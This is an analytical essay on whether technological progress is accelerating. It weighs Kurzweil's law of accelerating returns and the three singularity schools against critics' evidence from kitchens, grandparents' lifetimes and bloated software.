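# Uneven technological progress and the claim that technology is accelerating

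## What the claim of accelerating technology says, and what a lagging technology could disprove

The technological singularity is a supposed future period in which technology changes so fast, or so deeply, that people today cannot foresee what lies beyond it. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects an AI to match everything a human can do by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he puts the singularity at 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He bases these dates on the claim that technological progress has always been accelerating and will continue to accelerate.

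Critics reply that some things have hardly improved, such as kitchens, which do much what they did decades ago, and software, which still crashes. A lagging technology is one whose improvement rate is near zero or far below that of the fastest technologies. Whether it is a counterexample to the claim of acceleration depends on what is supposed to be accelerating, and advocates of the singularity have given several answers, sometimes in the same year.

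### Exponential growth and acceleration

The improvement rate of a technology is the percentage by which its performance, or its performance per dollar, rises in a year. Where that percentage stays the same, performance follows an exponential curve,

x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

in which x₀ is the performance at the start, t the time in years and g the growth rate. (For small values g and the yearly percentage nearly coincide: a g of 0.05 means an improvement rate of 5.1%.) The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69/g. Since t does not occur in it, the tenth doubling takes exactly as long as the first. Ed Felten, a computer scientist who doubts the singularity, offers some everyday cases in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A bank account at 1% interest doubles in about 70 years, an economy growing at 3% in about 23,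 and computing capacity that doubles every 18 months grows by about 60% a year.

Strictly, a technology accelerates only when its percentage rate of improvement rises. A technology that gets 40% better every year for fifty years ends up about twenty million times better than it began, but it has not accelerated in this sense. Its curve still bends upwards on an ordinary graph, because 40% of a large number is more than 40% of a small one, and people call that bend acceleration.

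For growth that does accelerate, take the equation

dx/dt = a · x^(1+ε), with ε above 0.

The growth rate is now a·x^ε, so the technology improves by a larger percentage the better it already is. The solution is x(t) = (x₀^(−ε) − ε·a·t)^(−1/ε). At t* = 1/(ε·a·x₀^ε) the bracket reaches zero and x becomes infinite. If the growth rate starts at 7% a year, this happens after about 14 years with ε = 1 and after about 143 years with ε = 0.1. With ε = 0 it never happens, and the technology doubles about every ten years. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, uses the same equation and remarks that almost any growth model with increasing returns reaches infinity in finite time.

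Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Kurzweil derived formulas for this kind of explosive growth in a 2005 appendix but, according to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), dismissed them because matter and energy seem to be finite. Sandberg thinks such an equation can still describe growth well until something outside the model intervenes. Felten doubts that much grows faster than exponentially at all. In a comment under the post, Paul Christiano objected that the human population's annual growth rate rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and then to 1%. If those figures are roughly right, acceleration in the strict sense has happened at least once, over a very long time and without any infinity.

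### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each stage of technology comes sooner than the last because people use the methods from one stage to build the next, as engineers use computers to design better computers. He adds that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and thinks both obey the law of accelerating returns.

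Individual technologies do reach limits, and the law allows for this. Each method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off near some limit. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes through the 1950s until they could shrink them no further and still keep the vacuum. Kurzweil (2020) recounts in *celebrating: 15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near* that transistors already had a strong niche in portable radios by then, and that they went on to replace tubes. Computing has passed through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth.

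The usual formula for an S-curve, which Sandberg gives as X′ = r(K − X)X with K as the ceiling, has a percentage growth rate of r(K − X), which falls from the start. No single paradigm of this shape therefore accelerates in the strict sense. For the chain of paradigms to accelerate, a successor must arrive in time and also improve faster than its predecessor did at the same stage of life. If every new paradigm repeated the old pace, the chain would produce steady exponential growth at best.

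For computing, Kurzweil has evidence that the pace did pick up. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars, at constant prices, of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. As improvement rates those are 26%, 41% and 100%. The curve he fitted to the data is

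log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but stays finite at every date. It implies a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and just under eleven months in 2025. The law, as applied to computing, could therefore be disproved. A doubling time that stayed at one year would contradict the fitted curve, even though it would still mean rapid progress.

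The theory behind the curve is less secure. Kurzweil assumes that computing power V is proportional to knowledge W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to V, which yields ordinary exponential growth. To get faster growth, he multiplies V by spending on computation and assumes that this spending also grows exponentially at a fixed rate. Sandberg questions the fixed rate, since better technology would presumably enrich the economy that pays for it. If the model includes that feedback, its solution becomes infinite in finite time, which is the result Kurzweil wanted to avoid.

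### Three meanings of the singularity

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and found three main groups among them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already distinguished the same three in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and had given each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive.

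The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, focuses on the arrival of minds greater than human, after which old models of the world stop working. He expected it between 2005 and 2030. Vinge noted that John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, which alone would bring only a glut of riches. Yudkowsky calls this school the Event Horizon. Its strong form holds that nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, also uses the image of the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole, but thinks people can infer a fair amount about what lies beyond it.

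The idea of an intelligence explosion dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, which could in turn design still better ones. Yudkowsky's strong version requires each improvement in intelligence to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, but it does not require progress to follow a smooth curve.

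Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the unpredictability that Vinge's school asserts and the sudden speedup we would expect from Good's argument. The long record of slow improvement in ordinary goods, which the kitchen objection cites, is relevant to a theory of smooth, general acceleration. It is much less relevant to a prediction about what happens once machines do research, and Sandberg doubts that historical growth data can support or refute that prediction at all.

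### Four scopes of the claim

Even within the talk of acceleration, the claim can be wide or narrow:

- Every technology accelerates.
- Technology accelerates on average.
- Information technology accelerates.
- AI research alone accelerates, or will once AI systems do much of it.

A single lagging technology refutes the claim that every technology is accelerating, and so does one that improves quickly but at a constant rate. Kurzweil's S-curves allow him to reply that the lagging technology is between paradigms, but this defence needs a time limit. If a plateau of any length counts as a pause before the next paradigm, no observation could be evidence against the claim.

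A claim about the average rate of improvement is much harder to disprove with examples of lagging technologies. Suppose that nine technologies out of ten stand still and the tenth goes from improving by 20% a year to improving by 40%. The mean improvement rate doubles, from 2% to 4%, even though most of the technologies have not improved. Whether this counts as general acceleration depends on the weights, since weighting by number of products, spending, or hours of use can give different answers. Useful evidence would be either improvement rates in earlier and later decades for a sample of technologies chosen without regard to their speed, or statistics for the economy as a whole. A list of unimproved appliances is a start, but a critic still has to show that the laggards carry a lot of weight.

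If the claim is limited to information technology, only a lagging information technology can count against it, so unreliable software is a more awkward example for Kurzweil than dishwashers are. To test this version of the claim, one would measure how long computation, data storage and data transmission take to double, and check whether those times keep shrinking.

The claim about AI research also has narrower and wider forms. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* separates a loop that needs only better AI software from loops that also need AI-driven progress in chip technology, or in both chip technology and chip production. Evidence for the claim would be AI systems reducing the time and labour needed for the next advance in AI, a process that several growth models describe. Levelling hardware performance would count against it, because Vinge predicted that performance would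 level off and runaway progress would never come if people could not automate hardware design. A lagging technology matters here only when AI research has to wait for it, as it might for a new chip factory.

### Lanier's objection to the charts

A dispute about the scope of the claim began in 2000, when Kurzweil and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) complained that the charts he saw at the event grouped unlike things together. One combined five kinds of calculating machine, and another ran from the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, to modern gadgets.

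Lanier also suspected Kurzweil of choosing points to fit the curve. He pointed out that a pessimist could do the same by plotting Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and then the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and concluding that space exploration was winding down. He thought Kurzweil's extrapolation was of the same type as this one, which he did not believe. Real exponential trends also often stop. Dinosaurs, for example, grew larger in a sort of arms race but did not keep growing indefinitely.

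Kurzweil answered Lanier in 2001 on Edge, a website where scientists and writers exchange ideas. He wrote that the trend became clearer as he plotted more machines, and he asked whether Lanier knew of a calculating device from 1901 with better price-performance than one from 2001.

This reply is partly fair for the computing chart. Calculations per second per dollar is the same quantity whether relays or transistors do the calculating, so the objection about blending technologies has little force. But nobody had denied that computers improved, and acceleration requires the doubling time to have shortened. Fame is not a neutral way to choose the early machines, and the choice matters because a few unusually good or bad ones around 1910 would change the slope of the first part of the curve.

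The charts of milestones are weaker evidence. They plot the time until the next great event against how long ago each event happened, with both axes logarithmic. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) responded to the charge that the events were selected to fit by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same straight line. But all the lists were compiled in modern times. Suppose people remember about as many great events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that, and as many again from the nine thousand before those. The gaps between remembered events will then grow in proportion to their age, and the chart will show a straight line whatever the true pace was. Combining more lists with the same bias does not remove it.

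Sandberg notes that memory and cherry-picking can bias lists of milestones, and describes two readings of one such list. The physicist Theodore Modis collected the milestones and found that a single large S-curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. By 2006 Kurzweil was warning readers not to extend the line on his milestone chart, and said its only purpose was to show that acceleration had occurred. The chart does not securely show this either, because the problem of memory bias remains unsolved.

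### From all technology to information

In his January 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that his law "applies to all of technology", though he added that information-based technologies allow the most precise measurements. He made a narrower claim in his reply to Lanier on Edge: "It is specifically the processing and movement of information that is growing exponentially."

Kurzweil agreed that transport was "resting at the top of an S-curve". Lanier had blamed lock-in, arguing that cars and freeways had become so entrenched that nothing better could displace them. Kurzweil thought this could not be the main cause, since the internet also needs an enormous infrastructure and kept expanding anyway. He argued that communication had met much of the need for transport. Colleagues in different parts of the country held virtual meetings where they would once have travelled or sent a package, so there was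 little pressure to invent a new way of moving people. He still expected new paradigms in transport eventually.

The explanation is ingenious and may be partly right, but Kurzweil supports it only with his own organisation's experience and gives no figures on travel. A video call can replace a flight to a meeting but not a washing machine or an oven, so if those appliances have stood still, something else must explain it.

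Limiting the claim to computing makes it easier to defend. Computing has a unit of performance, a century of data and a plausible feedback loop, and slow progress in ovens is not evidence against a claim about computers. But the narrower claim cannot, on its own, support forecasts about technology as a whole, such as Kurzweil's that the twenty-first century will see twenty thousand years of progress at today's rate.

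The claim also risks becoming true by definition, if a field counts as information technology only while it improves quickly. The category is loose enough for this to be a concern, since Kurzweil's examples include DNA sequencing, brain scanning and the shrinking of mechanical devices. Testing the claim would require choosing the list of fields before measuring their progress.

Kurzweil soon widened the claim again. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2005), he said that "information technology is encompassing everything", and his book of the same year predicts that within several decades it will encompass all human knowledge and proficiency. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* also describes the singularity as the spread of information technology to most physical and intellectual work, with economic growth rising from roughly 5% a year to between 70% and 100%. This version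 of the claim is a forecast of how far and how fast information technology will spread. Lagging technologies therefore become relevant again, because each slow field is one that the spread has not yet reached. They don't refute the forecast by themselves, since it gives them decades to catch up.

Rapid progress in information technology might not make machines correspondingly more intelligent. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a sceptical paper cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Transistor counts on the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Linear gains may still be large, and five tasks are a small sample. But someone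 who argues from faster computing to a singularity needs a further premise about what the faster computers will be able to do, which charts of calculations per dollar don't supply.

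## Arguments from experience about kitchens, grandparents and failing computers

Kurzweil argues mostly from charts, while many of his critics argue from experience. They cite the kitchens they cook in, the inventions that arrived during their lives, and the computers that slow down or crash on them. Most of these arguments appeared in magazine articles or blog posts, and they contain few measurements. But each depends on choices about what to count, when to date it and how much it matters, and anyone who collects better data has to make the same choices.

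### The kitchen test

The economist Paul Krugman has been comparing old and new kitchens since the mid-1990s. The blog post *Krugman and Stross* (2009) quotes him making the comparison in a conversation with the science fiction writer Charles Stross. He said that people today would find a 1950s kitchen a little cramped but would know what to do in it. People from the 1950s might just manage in a kitchen of 1909, but people from 1909 would be hopeless in a kitchen of 1859. He placed the big change between 1840 and the 1920s.

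Each of these steps covers about fifty years and brings less change than the one before. This argument is stronger than a complaint that kitchens look the same as ever, because detecting a slowdown requires comparing at least two periods.

Krugman also concluded that American life changed "immensely" more between 1918 and 1957 than it had since. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose book *The Great Stagnation* had just started a debate about whether progress was slowing, quoted this in January 2011 in Marginal Revolution's *The Kitchen Test*. The quote appears to come from Krugman's mid-1990s essay, which would make the two periods about equally long, at roughly 39 years each. By 2011 the slow period had lasted 54 years. Cowen added that he cooked in a 1950s kitchen, used the microwave reluctantly, and could not see that his cooking suffered.

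Alexander Field, whose history of kitchen technology Marginal Revolution also quotes, considered only three appliances in eight decades revolutionary: the automatic dishwasher, the garbage disposer and the microwave oven. He made fun of the electric can opener and the electric carving knife.

As an objection to accelerating technology, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Kitchens changed much more between 1918 and 1957 than they have since.
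2. Kitchens are a fair sample of the technology that people live with.
3. So the technology that people live with has changed more slowly since 1957.
4. So technology in general is not accelerating.

In a comment on Econlib (2011), an economics site, Cowen called income statistics the most important evidence for his case. He used the kitchen as an illustration, and it works well as one, but the second premise is a problem if the example is treated as a proof.

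*The Office Test* (2011), an anonymous blog post written on the day Cowen's post was circulating, compares offices instead of kitchens. The offices of 1918 and 1957 both had a desk, a phone, a typewriter and slide rules. By 2011 the office had computers running programs that nobody in 1957 could have imagined. The office therefore changed little in the first period and a great deal in the second, the opposite of the kitchen.

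The office is no more representative of technology as a whole than the kitchen. People mostly heat, cool and clean things in kitchens and mostly handle information in offices, so the contrast is what we would expect if information technology had advanced faster than everything else. Krugman and Kurzweil could both accept that. Neither example justifies the step from 3 to 4, for which a critic needs some way to combine progress in different areas into an overall measure.

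### Invention or spread

The first premise looks safer, but it depends on how one dates a kitchen. Megan McArdle, then an economics editor at *The Atlantic*, had lived with a kitchen installed in 1953, with its original refrigerator. In a reply to Krugman and Cowen, which the hostile blog post *Research and Development* (2011) quotes at length, she asked whether "a 1953 kitchen" means one with everything invented by 1953 or one with what a family on an average income could afford.

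She then weakened her case by claiming that 1953 kitchens had no stand mixers, blenders, food processors, slow cookers or electric drip coffee makers. Tom Levenson, writing at Balloon Juice, agreed that the food processors, slow cookers and drip coffee makers came later, but mixers and blenders were already decades old in 1953.

Levenson meant his dates to refute McArdle, but one of them supports her. He reports that a million Waring blenders had sold by 1954. The United States then had well over forty million households, so even if every one of those blenders went to a private home, at most about one home in forty had one. The average kitchen in 1953 therefore had no blender, even though blenders already existed.

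The table below lists both kinds of date. The mixer and blender dates come from Levenson, and most of the others come from Field. The Los Angeles Times' *High Tech at Home* dates the first dishwashers, and *Research and Development* dates the invention and first sale of the microwave oven.

| Appliance | Invention or first sale | Arrival in homes |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | late 19th century; automatic models in the 1930s | in significant numbers from the 1960s |
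| Stand mixer | 1908 | home model in 1919, cheaper rival in the 1930s |
| Blender | 1922 | a million sold by 1954 |
| Garbage disposer | 1950s | late 1960s |
| Microwave oven | 1946 | on sale in 1967, common later |

Krugman's fast period looks rather slow if we date kitchen appliances by their invention. The Los Angeles Times traces every familiar one except the microwave oven, the garbage disposer and the trash compactor to the Industrial Revolution, well before 1918. Dating appliances by when they became common puts the refrigerator in his fast period, since half of American households owned one by 1938. But it also puts all three of Field's revolutionary appliances in the slow period, because none of them reached many homes before the 1960s.

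Krugman's ranking probably still holds. A household that gets electricity, piped gas and a refrigerator has gained more than one that gets a dishwasher, a disposer and a microwave oven. *Research and Development* argues against McArdle that people went from chopping wood and cutting ice to electrical grids and gas lines, and that nothing since compares. That seems right, but it is a judgement about importance, and counting appliances would not have led to it.

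Dating technological change by when inventions became widespread also gives different answers for different countries. The Dish's *The Evolution Of The Modern Kitchen* (2013) quotes McArdle on a study by Bowden and Offer, according to which British households reached 50 percent refrigerator ownership about thirty years after American households did. She found this hard to believe. If it is true, many British kitchens went through their great change in the 1960s, in the middle of the period that Krugman calls slow. Refrigerators already existed, but British households took longer to buy them, and a test based on what households own partly measures how rich they are.

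Changes in kitchens show how fast technology reaches ordinary homes, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast people invent things. The feedback that Kurzweil describes can run for a long time before anything new appears in a kitchen.

### One lifetime against another

Other critics have compared whole lifetimes. The philosopher Nordmann (2008) compared his own with his grandmother's in *Singular Simplicity*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. She was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, and she saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Over those years, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to the information age and the birth-control pill. He had watched men walk on the moon, but little had come of it,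 and biotechnology and nanotechnology had not yet affected his life.

Nordmann's conclusion may be true, but he compares unequal spans of time. His grandmother lived for about eighty years, and he was about 52 when he wrote, so she had nearly three more decades to see things change.

He also changes his rule for dating technologies. Inventors had produced the telephone and a practical electric lamp by 1880, so his grandmother can only have seen them spread. Yet he puts the computer on her list of changes, though hardly anyone of her generation used one, and leaves biotechnology off his own list because it has not affected him. If we date everything by its effect on ordinary people, most of the computer's influence belongs on his list rather than hers.

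Phil (2014), a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, avoided the problem of unequal spans by comparing the first 49 years of an older man's life with his own first 49 years, up to 2014. He still thought the older man had seen more change. But he admitted that he could not think of a way to quantify this, and that he would have no answer to anyone who insisted that wireless internet access mattered as much as being able to phone someone miles away.

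The time span considered matters even more in *Singularity, Schmingularity* (2006), an essay by the programmer Ian Lance Taylor. Taylor argued that the biggest changes to daily life had happened more than a generation earlier. His list includes the locomotive, the steamship, the aeroplane, electric light, the car, the washing machine, television and the vaccines against smallpox and polio. He thought computers and the internet had changed daily life no more than television had.

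That list covers well over a century, and he compares it with a single generation. A long period will contain more great inventions than a short one if the pace is constant, and could do so even if the pace is rising. Suppose six generations produce five great inventions each and the seventh produces eight, a 60% increase in pace. The first six generations still produce more in total, with thirty inventions compared with eight.

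Memory also affects these lists, in the opposite direction to the bias in Kurzweil's milestone charts. A reader of Nordmann's article, signing as TomC, wrote that he too had thought little had changed in his lifetime. He then listed dozens of things that had affected people's lives since about 1957, including pacemakers, container shipping, cash machines, satellite navigation and email, and concluded that he had been wrong. He suggested that people forget small improvements because there are so many of them, but remember their grandparents' few big ones.

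A long list doesn't settle the matter either. TomC's includes 8-track tapes, role-playing games and BluRay discs. Another of Nordmann's readers noticed that the timeline printed with the article showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer, and joked that the result depends on the size of the icons. This applies to both sides, because once they agree on the dates, most of the remaining dispute is about how much importance to give each invention.

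Krugman (2016) makes one comparison that doesn't rely on lists or memory. Reviewing a history of American living standards by the economist Robert Gordon, he noted that urban Americans in 1940 could still visit homes of the 1870 type in the rural South, and that those who did were horrified. Modern visitors to a 1940 apartment would not be. But the Southern homes belonged to poor people, so the visitors were reacting partly to poverty and not just to seventy years of change. Krugman also wondered whether Gordon came from the wrong generation to appreciate recent technology, and suspected that social media do people more good than Gordon allows.

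In the same review, reprinted as *'Futurism' is in the past*, Krugman observed that there had been much less progress since 1970 than almost anyone expected. He pointed to *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that listed innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Most of their predictions failed. This is useful evidence about forecasters, and so relevant to readers of Kurzweil, but it is poor evidence of a slowdown, because progress can speed up and still fall short of expectations that were too high.

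### Which set of goods would people choose?

One way to compare inventions of different kinds is to ask people what they prefer. A contributor quoted on Econlib said he would rather earn $100,000 today than $100,000 in an earlier year, without any adjustment for inflation. The money would have bought more of most things back then, but not the things that did not yet exist. Anyone who shares this preference values the new goods more than the purchasing power lost to decades of rising prices.

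Krugman had used a similar test in 1996, in a passage that Econlib reproduces. He thought someone might well prefer the material living standard of a family at the 12th percentile of income in 1996 to that of the median family in 1950. The 1996 family would probably have a colour television, and perhaps a car.

This and his kitchen argument can both be true, even though this implies large gains over the decades in which kitchens supposedly did not change. Televisions and cars were not new inventions in 1996, and much of the gain came from old inventions becoming cheap enough for poor families. Living standards could also have risen a long way after 1950 and still have risen more slowly than before.

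This second point came up in the discussion of the choice test. A commenter on Econlib said that comparing 2010 with 1973 could show only that progress had continued. To test Cowen's claim that progress had slowed, the commenter argued, one must also ask whether people in 1973 would have gone back to 1936. The commenter guessed that they would have been even more reluctant. Both periods are 37 years, which makes this a cleaner comparison than any in the grandparent essays. Nobody in the exchange carried it out, and it would be hard to do because few people now remember life in both 1936 and 1973.

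### When a need is already met

Kitchens may also have changed little because people already had what they wanted from them. Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?*, a reply to Nordmann, concedes his account of ordinary life, accepting that a middle-class American family of the 1950s lived about as comfortably as one does now. It suggests that by then rich countries had reached a "good enough" point in basic physical arrangements.

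Nordmann's statistic on child mortality shows how this can mislead. Suppose that 100 children in every thousand die young, and medicine cuts the rate by 80%, to 20, saving 80 children in every thousand. A second 80% cut lowers the rate from 20 to 4 and saves 16. Someone who judges progress by its effect on families will see a sharp slowdown, although the improvement rate, as defined earlier, is unchanged. Further progress becomes harder to notice as a need comes closer to being fully met.

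This is probably only a partial explanation for kitchens. A refrigerator that keeps food at the right temperature can't do that job much better, so further progress has to be in its price or electricity use, which need measuring. But many people would still like a machine that makes dinner, so Krugman's critics cannot say that the demand for one has gone away. Nick Whitaker's *Better eats*, an essay for the magazine *Works in Progress*, cites a survey in which only 10% of Americans said they loved to cook.

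Whitaker agrees that the kitchen looks much as it did in 1960, but argues that progress bypassed it. Factories, freezers and microwave ovens produced the ready meal, which he thinks, following the economist Tim Harford, saved people more time than the washing machine did. Before washing machines, people put up with dirtier clothes, so the machine partly gave them cleaner clothes instead of free time. But they could not go without dinner, so ready meals replaced cooking they would otherwise have had to do. For people who do cook, Whitaker points to recipes and techniques, such as a bread dough that needs no kneading if it stands for 12 to 18 hours. Like the ready meal, these would not appear in an inventory of kitchen equipment.

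McArdle made the same kind of argument about ingredients. Her mother grew up in a farm town and went without fresh produce for six to eight months of the year, according to the passage Balloon Juice quotes. In a later article, excerpted in *why we eat better today* (2015), McArdle wrote that an average housewife in 1950 could not have afforded forty spices or fresh green beans all winter. Levenson replied that refrigerated transport was old. Meatpackers were sending 3,000 carcasses a week to Boston in ice-cooled railway cars by the early 1880s, and American railways had 183,000 refrigerated cars by 1930. McArdle had credited trade agreements, air freight and container ships, so this corrects her history. But it shows only that fresh food could travel, not that ordinary families in her mother's town could buy it in February.

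These replies weaken the claim that the kitchen has not changed, but they don't show that progress is accelerating. Better bread recipes and cheaper winter beans are compatible with slow progress, steady progress or a long decline in the rate of progress, and neither Whitaker nor McArdle measures the rate.

The Foresight Institute post also argues that the slowdown is partly an illusion created by politics. It says that consumer technologies and nuclear power attract opponents, while basic science has faced less resistance and has kept advancing. This would leave a stock of unused knowledge that a more enthusiastic culture could turn into visible progress very quickly. Some countries have been much friendlier to new technology than others, so the idea could in principle be tested by checking whether their homes have improved more. The post doesn't make this comparison, and better ovens do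 not seem to have met with much protest.

### The exception for artificial intelligence

Taylor did not think that designer organisms, nanotechnology or fusion power would make one another arrive sooner, so he disagreed with Kurzweil about the feedback central to the law of accelerating returns. But *Singularity, Schmingularity* makes an exception for true artificial intelligence. Taylor wrote that it might be no smarter than people and could still speed up development, because its owners could copy it and set every copy to work on one problem. Futurismic's *Krugman on slowing pace of change* (2009) also lists AI, biotechnology and radical life extension among the things that Krugman thought could change the pace.

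Taylor saw no reason to expect such an AI soon. He wrote in 2006 that fifty years of research had mainly cleared away misconceptions about intelligence. That was a reasonable reading of the field at the time, but this part of his essay has dated most.

Taylor's remaining argument is that people can handle only so much complexity. They resist what they cannot understand, and established interests resist what threatens them, so even a true AI would find society slow to change. Resistance from established interests is plausible, but the claim that people resist what they cannot understand is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. He describes buying a plastic paddling pool for a child without needing to know about the oil, the factory, the shipping or the cash register behind it, and concludes that simple interfaces hide complexity very well and will go on doing so. If so, people can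 adopt technologies they do not understand at all, as they do when they use a microwave oven.

TomC, commenting on Nordmann's article, also thought the real question was whether people could build a self-improving AI. He wrote that a history of acceleration would support the singularity but is "not a necessary condition" for it.

### Lanier's case against software

Unlike an old kitchen, failing software is relevant even to Kurzweil's narrower claim about information technology. Lanier, whose doubts about the charts came up earlier, based his main argument on software in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay Edge published in 2000. He thought software followed, if anything, "a reverse Moore's Law", with programs becoming slower and more bloated as processors became faster.

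He began with a file index. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop had read through all his files in advance so that he could search them by content. The indexing took about an hour. His new laptop was far faster and had far more storage, but indexing now had to run overnight.

One cause Lanier gives is that, for many problems, doubling the size more than doubles the work. If a program has to compare every item with every other, the work grows with the square of the number of items. Ten times as many items mean a hundred times as much work, so a computer that is ten times faster still takes ten times as long. The work grows much faster for a program that tries every combination of n yes-or-no choices. It has 2ⁿ combinations to check, so each added choice doubles the work. If the computer's speed doubles every year, the number of choices the program can handle in a given time grows only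 linearly, by one a year.

A second cause is that the parts of a computer improve at different rates. In Lanier's case, disks had grown faster than the connections that carried data to and from them. The time needed to read a whole disk is its capacity divided by the speed of the connection. If capacity rises a hundredfold and connection speed tenfold (invented figures, but consistent with his story), reading it takes ten hours instead of one. A faster processor would not help, because the connection limits how quickly data arrives. Nordmann later made a similar point about medicine. A "lab on a chip" can take many more measurements from a drop of blood, but doctors can do little with them until biology, pathology and physiology catch up.

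Lanier calls the third cause brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so a small error can stop a large program, whereas many physical structures would only weaken. As programs grow, they come to depend on old code that nobody dares to replace, and pieces written in different contexts conflict in subtle ways. Programmers could plan ahead to make their successors' work easier, but this takes time, and faster processors create pressure to release new versions quickly.

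Other computer scientists had complained about bloat before Lanier. Wirth's law, named after Niklaus Wirth and his 1995 article "A Plea for Lean Software", holds that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. Wirth credited the idea to his colleague Martin Reiser and blamed fast hardware and customers who could not tell essential features from ones that were just nice to have.

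Lanier then asks whether software is unwieldy by nature or only because people make mistakes. In the next part of *One Half a Manifesto*, he suggests that it may be unwieldy by nature, and compares it with evolution. Both build up layers that change at different speeds, and the slow layers usually limit the whole. Germs soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Similarly, a programmer can write a small web application quickly, but it won't differ much from others written quickly. Lanier himself says this support is only metaphorical, and it is the weakest part of the essay. The slowness of evolution is weak evidence about engineers, because they can throw away a design and start again.

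He jokes about robots begging people to reboot them, but his conclusion is more modest. He sees no evidence that Moore's law is steep enough to outrun these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He therefore leaves room for better software but rejects the assumption that faster chips will deliver it automatically.

The index story supports that conclusion less well than it seems to, because Lanier doesn't say how many files he had on each laptop. With the invented figures above, the new machine indexes ten times as much text per hour as the old one, and it runs all night only because it has a hundred times as much to index. Whether performance has improved or worsened tenfold depends on whether it is measured by indexing speed or by time to finish. The story does show that a user's experience can get worse while every component improves.

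### Kurzweil's answer

In his reply on Edge, Kurzweil invited Lanier to use a fifteen-year-old computer. He thought Lanier had forgotten how limited and unresponsive the old machines were. In his view, programs respond slowly mainly because users keep asking for more functions. If users accepted a fixed set of functions, faster hardware would soon remove the delays. This is a fair answer to the complaint about slow keypresses and fits the index, but it does not address brittleness.

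*One Half an Argument* uses speech recognition software as an example of falling prices. In 1985 a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training, and could not handle continuous speech. By 2001 a $50 program recognized 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training, could handle continuous speech, and was much more accurate.

If we count only the price, this is a hundredfold gain in sixteen years, or about 33% a year. If we count words of vocabulary per dollar, the gain is ten-thousandfold, or about 78% a year. Even the lower rate is far from stagnation, but the two differ so much that any single number for the progress of software could mislead.

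Kurzweil was less bullish about writing software, which he had been doing for forty years. He said that three or four of his people could now achieve in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year a quarter of a century earlier. From this he estimated that software productivity doubles about every six years. The estimate roughly matches the anecdote. A dozen people working for a year put in 144 months of labour, while three or four people working for three or four months put in 9 to 16. Productivity therefore rose by a factor of 9 to 16, or somewhat more if the old projects were larger. Doubling every six years would give a factor of 18 over 25 years.

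This is a substantial concession. A six-year doubling time means an annual improvement rate of about 12%, against 100% for processor performance per dollar. Over 24 years, productivity in writing software would rise 16-fold and processor performance per dollar nearly 17-million-fold. A constant six-year doubling time is also not acceleration in the strict sense. Kurzweil wrote that software had "a lower exponent" but was still growing exponentially. He thus accepts that progress within information technology is uneven and denies only that the slow part has stopped. His evidence, like Cowen's, is one experienced person's report on his own workplace.

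None of these figures measures software reliability, which is the probability that a program runs without failure for a given time in given conditions of use. Programs can become cheaper without becoming more reliable, and higher productivity may even lead to more failures. A team that writes 18 times as much code as before, with the same number of errors per thousand lines, leaves 18 times as many faults for users to run into. Finding out whether this happens requires counting the failures.

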